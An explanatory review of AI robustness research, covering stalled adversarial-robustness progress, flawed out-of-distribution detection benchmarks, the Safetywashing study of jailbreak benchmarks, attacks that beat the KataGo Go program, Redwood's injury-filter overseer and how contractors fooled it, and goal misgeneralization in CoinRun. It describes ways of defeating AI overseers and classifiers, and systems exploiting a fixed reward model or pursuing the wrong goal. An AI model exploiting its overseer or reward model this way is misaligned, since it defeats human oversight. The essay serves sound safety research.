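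In his talk, Carlini said that progress had looked roughly linear in 2020, and that extending the line would have given about 90% robust accuracy by 2024. He argued that it levelled off instead. Progress did slow, with robust accuracy rising by almost 22 points from 2018 to October 2020 and by about 8 points from then to 2024. Gains naturally get smaller as a score approaches 100%, but the share of remaining errors that researchers eliminated also fell, from 39% in the first period to 23% in the second.

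The lack of any gain since 2024 is harder to interpret. All 98 models that Bunzel took from this CIFAR-10 list date from 2018 to 2024, so there may have been few new attempts. Someone could also have built a better model without submitting it.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger models and more data could close the gap. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted an equation to the results. For images as good as real ones, it simplifies to

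loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not, which implies a maximum accuracy of about 90%.

The equation also led to more efficient training. A model less than a third the size of the previous record holder, by Wang and colleagues, scored 71.59% with the same amount of computation, about a point higher. Some of the slow progress therefore came from poor choices of model and dataset size. But the record of 73.71% took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰, up to a billion times as many. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

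To measure human performance, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had got wrong, and GPT-4 labelled them too. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have been right about the 7,371 images the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some now looked like a different animal or object, and others showed nothing recognisable.

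This is a problem for the standard rules, which assume that ε is too small to change the true label. It also counts against Carlini's claim that any five-year-old could solve the problem. But the human figure is rough, because only three people took part, all from the research team. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the figure doesn't show how people would do against images designed to fool them. The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may also be partly luck, because the prediction extends far beyond any model the team trained.

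Invalid images do not explain why progress slowed where it did, because they make up only about 7% of the test set and the best model gets 26% wrong. Without them, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. Carlini's view that the field is stuck well short of human performance therefore still holds, though perfect robustness was never a reasonable target at this ε.

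### Difficulty, weak tests and incentives

Weak testing is the best explanation for the false claims. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques to break some defences, so the defences' developers could hardly have used those techniques in their own tests. But in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues needed only known tools, which the developers could have used themselves, and described the problem as "methodological rather than technical". Changing one line of Sabre's original code was enough to break that defence.

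But the difficulty of the problem is the more convincing explanation for the slowdown among the best models. Weak testing can't explain it, because these models all face the same strong attacks. The scaling results also point to difficulty, since they show that extra computation improves robustness only slightly. Carlini suggested that the field may have chosen too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who has complete access to the model and can alter any pixel. A less powerful attacker might be easier to stop and more realistic.

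The difficulty of the problem may also have encouraged weak tests. When honest progress amounts to a point or two a year, a paper reporting a huge gain stands out, and Carlini thinks reviewers find such papers tempting. In 2020, he estimated that each of the three main machine learning conferences received between 50 and 100 defence papers at a time, too many for the available experts to review. He also noted that authors who spend six months on a defence gain nothing by breaking it, because they can't publish the negative result. Papers that claimed protection only against limited attackers had trouble getting accepted, which gave authors a reason to claim too much.

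Most of the evidence about incentives is one experienced researcher's account. RobustBench offers a partial check, because its maintainers run the tests and gain nothing from a high score. Four models on its list have a robust accuracy below 2%, and all four are from 2019 or 2020. The lowest score among models from 2021 or later is 40.41%. We would expect this if independent testing discouraged false claims, but authors may not submit defences that do badly under AutoAttack, and Sabre is not on the list. A better test would be to attack the defences in a random sample of papers accepted and rejected by the same conference, to see whether reviewers favour defences with overstated results.

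## Audits of what the benchmarks measure

An adaptive attack can show that a defence's published score is too high. For detectors of unfamiliar inputs, even a score that is accurate for the test images can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Several groups have therefore audited the test sets, and others have asked whether the same scores would rise anyway as ordinary models improve.

### The 2016 baseline

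Before 2016, research on detecting anomalies with deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided this by reusing well-known datasets. They trained a classifier on one dataset, then tested it on new examples from that dataset mixed with examples from another. Anything from the other dataset counted as unfamiliar, so nobody had to label it. They measured how well the classifier's maximum softmax probability separated the two groups.

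| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes) | Pictures of scenes | 0.91 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 |
| English speech | The same speech with street noise | 1.00 |
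| English speech | Chinese speech | 0.85 |

They separately tested whether low confidence could reveal the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs. The AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. Detecting these mistakes is closer to what Amodei and colleagues had wanted, a model that can detect when it is performing badly. Later benchmarks mostly test whether a model can tell one dataset from another.

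A detector can be good at spotting unusual inputs without being good at spotting the network's mistakes. One speech network misclassified 29.69% of short slices of ordinary audio and 30.43% of slices from distorted recordings, so the distortion had almost no effect on its accuracy. Using the network's confidence to detect unusual recordings gave an average AUROC of 0.80 across nine tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel then attached an "abnormality module", extra layers that try to reconstruct the input and learn to tell clean examples from noisy ones, and the average rose to 0.97. The better detector was flagging recordings that the network classified about as accurately as ordinary ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel thought this could be useful in practice, but most of these flags would be false alarms if they were used to warn of silent failure.

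They advised other researchers to test detectors on text as well as images, because a method that works on images may not work elsewhere. Much of the later work kept their format but tested only images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly alters each input before measuring confidence. It reportedly beat the baseline "by a large margin". However, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists ODIN among several methods whose developers chose their settings using the test images, which tends to make results too optimistic.

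### OpenOOD

By 2022 there were dozens of out-of-distribution detection methods, but few had been evaluated on the same test. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) complained that some researchers reported results only for datasets on which their methods did well. Others worked on benchmarks where scores already exceeded 99%, so a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% meant little.

OpenOOD did for detectors roughly what RobustBench did for adversarial defences. Yang and colleagues put 35 methods into one program with the same image processing and set up nine benchmarks. They divided unfamiliar images into near and far. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of other objects are near, while digits, textures and scenes are far and usually easier to detect. They removed 1,207 images from one of the near sets because those images showed CIFAR-10 classes.

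Version 1.5 added results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues supplied separate images for choosing settings, so developers no longer had to use the test images. They also corrected a mistake in the first version, where the unfamiliar images used to train some detectors shared categories with the test images. Those detectors could therefore do well by recognising categories they had already seen.

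Yang and colleagues concluded that the field had made significant progress. But they also found that simple changes to the training images could produce the best score, and that methods applied to an already trained classifier were generally no worse than those requiring new training. Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on every dataset.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) is less favourable to newer methods. It tested eleven detection methods, including the 2016 baseline, with a wide range of ImageNet classifiers. Only relative Mahalanobis distance and two closely related methods that use cosine similarity beat the baseline fairly consistently. All three compare an input's features, the numbers in the network's last layer before its outputs, with the typical features of each training class. Other methods did better than the baseline with some classifiers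 and worse with others, so a developer can't assume that a method will work with a classifier it hasn't been tested with.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

The format that Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced works only if the second dataset is unfamiliar. This is hard to ensure for ImageNet, because its thousand classes cover many everyday things. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and counted those that showed an ImageNet class, leaving out unclear cases.

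| Test set | Share with familiar objects | Example of an overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | "Hayfield" and the ImageNet class "hay" |
| Species | 57.0% | Fungi and "mushroom" |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard half | 41.6% | "Rainbow lorikeet" and "lorikeet" |
| Textures | 25.6% | "Bubbly" and "bubble" |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | "Pickle" and "cucumber" |

Some overlaps come from the category names, as in these examples. Others are accidental, such as a plate beside a table knife or an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. Only two of the test sets had little contamination, OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a set of plant photographs (2.5%).

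Even a perfect detector would look poor on the Places images. Researchers often set the threshold so that a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of supposedly unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. This share is the miss rate, known in the literature as FPR@95. Suppose the detector treats the familiar objects in Places like any others and accepts 95% of them. Its miss rate is then

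0.595 × 0.95 = 0.57

although it has not accepted a single unfamiliar image. Its AUROC is

0.405 × 1 + 0.595 × 0.5 = 0.70

because it ranks every truly unfamiliar image correctly but can only guess when both images are familiar.

Contamination can also make a weak classifier look better than a strong one. One photograph of an empty desert road included a pole, which is an ImageNet class. A strong network confidently recognised the pole, and the test counted this as a failure to detect an unfamiliar image. A weaker network missed the pole and had low confidence, so it got credit for detecting the image as unfamiliar.

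When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the detectors' miss rates fell, in some cases by more than half. The gap between methods also widened. On Species, the baseline improved by 25.6% and a detector that uses Mahalanobis distance by 33.2%. The published figures had understated how well these detectors worked, the opposite of the error that weak attacks caused in evaluations of adversarial defences.

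Cleaner data also exposed real failures. For a new test set called NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues personally checked 5,879 images in 64 classes. The best detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often took for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it took for bagels. A network trained on a larger version of ImageNet with a class for fur seals recognised 92% of the same seals. The images therefore contain enough information to tell the animals apart, but a network trained on only the thousand standard classes doesn't use it.

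They also ran 17 simple tests with artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones. Relative Mahalanobis distance, one of the few methods that regularly beat the baseline on photographs, failed more than one of these tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance, when used with one common type of network, accepted every black, white and grey image as familiar. This failure could matter more in a real product than confusing two kinds of seal, because a broken or covered camera could easily produce such images.

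Researchers have adopted the cleaner datasets, though not exclusively. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, a hand-curated set of 31,807 images in 637 classes. It also calls ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark. OpenOOD v1.5 pairs NINCO with 980 categories from the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Unless OpenOOD's maintainers removed most of the overlaps, nearly half of the images in those categories may show familiar objects.

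### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that most detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity, a problem that clean images would not fix. Some detectors measure whether a classifier is unsure which label to choose, and others measure whether its features are unusual, but neither has to be true of an unfamiliar input.

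Their simplest example is a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Training had given the network features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs have much the same features. The team scored each image with the Mahalanobis distance:

s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of features for image x, μ_c is the average for class c, and the matrix Σ records how the features vary within classes, so a given distance counts for more in a direction where the training images hardly differ. A dog should be far from all three averages and get a low score, but the dogs overlapped almost completely with the cats, and the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

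A network's uncertainty about an image's label can be a misleading sign that the image is unfamiliar, even when the network's features are good. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable and low confidence in any single label is appropriate. Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based detectors distinguished these photographs from the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD, and found an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also be very confident about images of things they were never trained on. Across 14 classifiers, detectors of this kind accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when they accepted 95% of familiar ones.

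Some of Li and colleagues' other examples are weaker. They report that detectors do no better than chance on the "striped" class from Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had noted that this class often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of the apparent errors may be correct. Li and colleagues also trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and treated a different dataset for the same task as out-of-distribution. The detectors accepted at least 95% of it, but both datasets use the same labels, so a user might well want the model to answer.

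They tested several proposed remedies. One adds an extra class for unfamiliar things. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of unfamiliar things, later flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but missed hamsters and mice. Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on images that showed familiar classes in altered conditions, such as fog.

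Another approach models the familiar data directly and flags inputs with low probability density. Li and colleagues show that this can fail even in one dimension, though it seems closer to the right question. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs come from the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so the method flags either both or neither. But if both kinds of input are equally common, an input of 2 is about 7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while an input of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar.

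The AUROC of the perfect model works out at about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the mean far below zero gives lower numbers a higher density, and its AUROC is about 0.92, the best possible. A better description of the familiar data can therefore make a worse detector. What matters is the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and the training data contain no information about the top half. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with ImageNet features, where detection improved steadily as they made their model of the data less accurate.

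Li and colleagues also describe some of the remaining error as impossible to remove. To estimate it, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the network's features, then counted its mistakes. On ImageNet-OOD, this error exceeded 5% even with the largest network they tried, which had learned from internet-scale data. The estimate applies only to linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might find differences that they miss. The error also fell, though slowly, as networks grew.

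They advise deciding first whether a system should detect a shift or cope with it. Most benchmarks test only detection. OpenOOD v1.5 includes a "full-spectrum" test, in which a detector trained on dogs must accept a blurry photograph of a dog but still reject new kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues found that every current method struggled with this test.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

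In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that, in several settings, no method trained only on familiar examples can come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input.

A small example shows why overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one of the impossible cases. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar ones lie between 2 and 3, a detector that accepts everything from 0 to 1 makes no errors. If they lie between 0.5 and 1, the same detector is wrong half the time. Rejecting everything above 0.5 would reduce the error rate to 25%, but it would also raise the error rate in the first case from zero to 25%. The training data are identical in both cases, so even a million more familiar examples would not help choose the right rule.

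Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector can represent only a limited range of rules. They found that it can be learned in some cases, such as when the number of inputs is finite, there is no overlap and the model is sufficiently flexible. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that the practical value of this guarantee is unclear.

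The theorems concern detectors that must work for every kind of unfamiliar input the setting allows. A developer who only wants to catch a covered camera can collect examples of black images and doesn't need a guarantee that covers every kind. Safety researchers hoped for a detector that would also catch shifts nobody had picked in advance, which is much closer to what the theorems cover.

### Detection and ordinary accuracy

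Even on a sound benchmark, scores might rise with little contribution from detection research. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that a classifier's ability to reject unknown classes was highly correlated with its ordinary accuracy on known ones, across different designs and training methods. When they made a simple detector's classifier more accurate, the detector matched or beat the best published results on several benchmarks. The leading method kept only a marginal advantage after they improved its classifier in the same way.

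Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar pattern for the 2016 baseline, whose miss rate on NINCO fell roughly linearly as the classifier's accuracy rose. But this relationship disappeared when they used the best available detector for each network. Some networks with very high accuracy had surprisingly poor detection, and one with only 82% accuracy beat every network trained on standard ImageNet alone. General progress in image classification therefore improved the simplest detector automatically, while the better detectors depended more on what the network had learned in pretraining.

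Accuracy under distribution shift is also closely tied to ordinary accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many classifiers on familiar data and shifted versions of it, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Classifiers that did better on one usually did better on the other, regardless of their design or how long they had trained. According to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), several earlier groups had observed the same relationship.

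A strong correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy doesn't mean that better classifiers will soon cope with any shift. If every classifier lost exactly 30 points when conditions changed, the correlation would be perfect, but a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy would still get 35% of the shifted images wrong. Miller and colleagues also found the correlation to be weaker for some artificial image distortions and for a dataset of tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse it, so that classifiers with better ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. Medical data can easily have both faults, and a developer who saw only the ordinary accuracy would then choose the wrong model.

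### Safety benchmarks and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of test to safety benchmarks for language models. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks, the last-named author, had helped to create ImageNet-A, one of the benchmarks in the study, so the results count against some of his own earlier work.

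Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They collected the models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test results that varied most across the models. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.58, and a very small model from Alibaba scored −7.56.

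They then compared this score with each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For vision models, they measured capability by ImageNet accuracy.

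| Robustness benchmark | Content | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes of wording | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get past a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |
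| GCG | Text that a gradient search finds and adds to a harmful request | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Gradient attack with ε = 8/255 | −41.8% |

Benchmark scores are oriented so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less robust. Among 63 adversarially trained networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were on average slightly easier to fool with PGD under the standard rules for attacking photographs. Robustness to this attack was therefore not a by-product of better classification, and progress on it required separate work. This result counts in favour of using those rules in a benchmark, although Gilmer and colleagues had criticised them as unrealistic.

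ANLI and ImageNet-A also began as adversarial tests, made up of examples chosen because they defeated the models of the time. Later models handled many of these fixed examples just because they were better in general. AdvGLUE has a similar weakness. The ordinary language tasks it is based on had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so adding the attacks barely changed what the benchmark measured.

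The jailbreak results are less certain. A correlation of −31.4% across 26 models is within the margin of error of zero, and many of the models were closely related. The attacks were also fixed in advance and designed for other models, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well these models would withstand an adaptive attack.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. Ren and colleagues tested calibration, which is good when a model that claims 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy in language models. A more direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second quantity, the average of

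p × (1 − p)

where p is the true chance of being right at each level of confidence. A model that is right 99% of the time and always claims 99% confidence adds 0.0099. One that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% adds 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a much better Brier score.

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability, including some on alignment. MT-Bench, which measures how helpful a chat model's answers are, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, and two datasets for research on scalable oversight had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8%. On this evidence, the older image attacks tracked general progress less closely than many benchmarks on topics that sound closer to advanced AI.

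However, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is valuable. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation also does not make a property unimportant, because a model can rank first and still fail far too often for its intended use. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should leave problems with high correlations to general progress and work on those that will persist in larger models. This advice is sensible if capable models become reliable before anyone depends on them. If companies deploy them earlier, work on these problems could still prevent harm.

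The correlations also compare whole models, so they do not show whether a particular detector or defence improves the model it runs on. Ren and colleagues left anomaly detection out of their study, but they noted that researchers in OOD detection commonly hold the classifier fixed when they compare methods, which controls for capability. Early papers on blurred and otherwise corrupted images adjusted their scores for ordinary accuracy, but later ones moved away from this. If OOD detection researchers also stopped holding the classifier fixed, a company could switch to a more accurate classifier, keep the 2016 baseline as its detector, and report the higher score as progress on safety.

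## Experiments closer to the original safety concern

Image benchmarks give only indirect evidence about a system that exploits another model's errors or competently pursues the wrong goal. Several groups have created these situations in experiments with Go programs, a story-writing model, a video game and small language models. None of the experiments that involved an attacker limited it to a perturbation budget.

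### An attacker that beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The game is a good test of whether skill brings robustness, because the best programs are far stronger than any person, they train against an opponent, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Users can make KataGo stronger by raising the number of "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move.

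The team trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the parameters or gradients. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

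One attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A new attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo, leads it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

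| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (patched version) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker's 72% win rate has a margin of error of about 12 points, but even at the lower end it wins more often than it loses. More search therefore makes KataGo harder to beat but does not stop the attack from working.

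The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It wins only because it has found a specific weakness, which people can exploit too. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

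### Three defences in Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with the ring attack under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. This mild form of adversarial training worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a later version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

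In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after KataGo had received more than twice as much adversarial training. The original attacker never beat the December 2023 version, but its win rate rose to 92% after further training that took 8% as much computation as the defence. The team also found a different attack, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for no benefit. KataGo's developers added examples of the new attacks to its training, but another ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

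Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of training, in each of which they trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat KataGo again. The final KataGo could beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, despite being trained with only 26% as much computation as KataGo. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The training had therefore made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more.

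They also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so it might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. The team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. By their estimate it reached the level of top human players, but a ring attack still won 78% of games against it. The weakness may instead come from self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistakes.

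These results are strong evidence that high average performance does not ensure robustness. KataGo lost in a way that a novice can easily learn to avoid. The defences failed much as many image defences had, working against a fixed attack but not against an adaptive one. An unreasonable perturbation budget cannot explain these failures, however, because the attacker played by the ordinary rules.

However, a robust Go program may still be possible. Learning to resist any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a faster way of finding attacks would let developers train against many more. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and both studies concentrated on KataGo.

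An attacker who can practise against a frozen copy of the defender has a large advantage, and a defender that kept learning might do better. But an AI system trained against a fixed reward model has the same advantage as the attacker, because the system can try millions of outputs against it. This is one reason FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study of defences, has warned about vulnerable AI overseers.

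### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studies an overseer that checks a language model's output. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a method for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless substitute, they chose a task in which the model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes the next one, which must never introduce a physical injury. The model writes candidate sentences, and the overseer, a classifier with 304 million parameters, rejects any that seem to describe an injury.

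Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then attacked it in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to its training data each time. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and ranked replacements by how much each would lower the injury score. Attacks could use any text that people agreed described an injury, so this was much closer to unrestricted attack than most work on images.

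The team could also make the filter extremely strict. The final classifier rejected any sentence it scored above 0.18%. This excluded about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the writing model could generate another when one was rejected. When contractors compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected if filtering did not affect quality.

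The table shows how long contractors took on average to find an example that fooled the classifier, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training doubled the effort an attacker needed. But a persistent attacker could still expect to succeed about every half hour, so the model was far less reliable than the team wanted.

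The training had no visible effect on ordinary failures. The original classifier and the final one each missed two of the 2,447 injurious sentences in a random sample. This test could hardly have detected an improvement, because halving the failure rate would have reduced the expected number of misses from about two to about one. Even so, Ziegler and colleagues had to collect labels for 100,033 examples to run it.

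Redwood later said that its first announcement had been too positive. It had hoped to build a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, produced an injury, but it fell well short. After finishing the paper, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died earlier, so the classifier had little training on blatant ones.

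Redwood also suspected that part of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, rather than getting better at recognising injuries. Yet with an ordinary threshold of 50%, it passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training, most of which described injuries.

The choice of task limits what we can learn from the experiment about capable systems, because the classifier usually failed when it did not understand a sentence, and a larger model would understand more. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive at the time, agreed that the right comparison was mainstream work on examples that people write to fool language models, such as ANLI. Ren and colleagues found that performance on ANLI closely tracks general capability. Redwood concluded that future experiments should use catastrophes that require competence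 and that a capable model could avoid if trained with the right incentives. It did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since a larger classifier and more frequent retraining might have worked better.

### Detecting a misplaced coin

In goal misgeneralization, a capable system pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the first empirical demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall.

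Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand wall earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training steered the agent toward the coin instead of the wall. A detector that flagged the misplaced coin could stop the agent and call for help, the kind of protection safety researchers hoped OOD detection would provide.

Trinh, Nguyen, Plaut and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on the usual levels and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the ordinary agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked equally often.

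Five of the methods measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One used the probability of its most likely action, much like the 2016 baseline for image classifiers. Another used entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many actions. All five did better than an agent that never asked for help. But the agent mostly asked for help after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin on the way.

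The team also tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to place familiar inputs close together and gives a high score to anything that lands far away. It did better than the uncertainty scores when it used the agent's internal features, but only slightly better when it used the raw image. Asking for help at random clearly beat all five uncertainty scores and roughly matched Deep-SVDD.

Plaut and colleagues have since reported that a simple rule beats the sophisticated detectors in CoinRun and a maze game. Under this rule, the agent asks for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. This works in a game because running past a coin does no damage and the expert can lead the agent back, but if an agent deleted the wrong files, help would come too late.

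### How a wrong goal can look familiar

Trinh and colleagues looked for the cause by training two further programs to decide when to ask for help. They trained both on the levels with misplaced coins, so the programs are not practical detectors, but they show what information was available. The program that received the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. The agent's features apparently contained no information about the coin itself.

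That would explain why the scores failed. Write φ(x) for the agent's features on screen x, and let x′ be the same screen with a coin added in the middle. If the features leave out the coin, then

φ(x′) = φ(x), and so s(φ(x′)) = s(φ(x))

for any score s calculated from them. Suppose the agent moves right with 95% probability on x. It will do the same on x′, and no threshold on its confidence can separate the two screens. Li and colleagues' image classifier had a similar problem with dogs, because it had learned only the features that separate cats from vehicles.

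A detector that uses the whole screen avoids this problem, but a general measure of how unusual a screen looks provides no basis for giving the coin more weight than the scenery. The coin covers very few pixels, while backgrounds and monsters differ from level to level. The training rewards provide no such basis either, because the coin's position never affected them.

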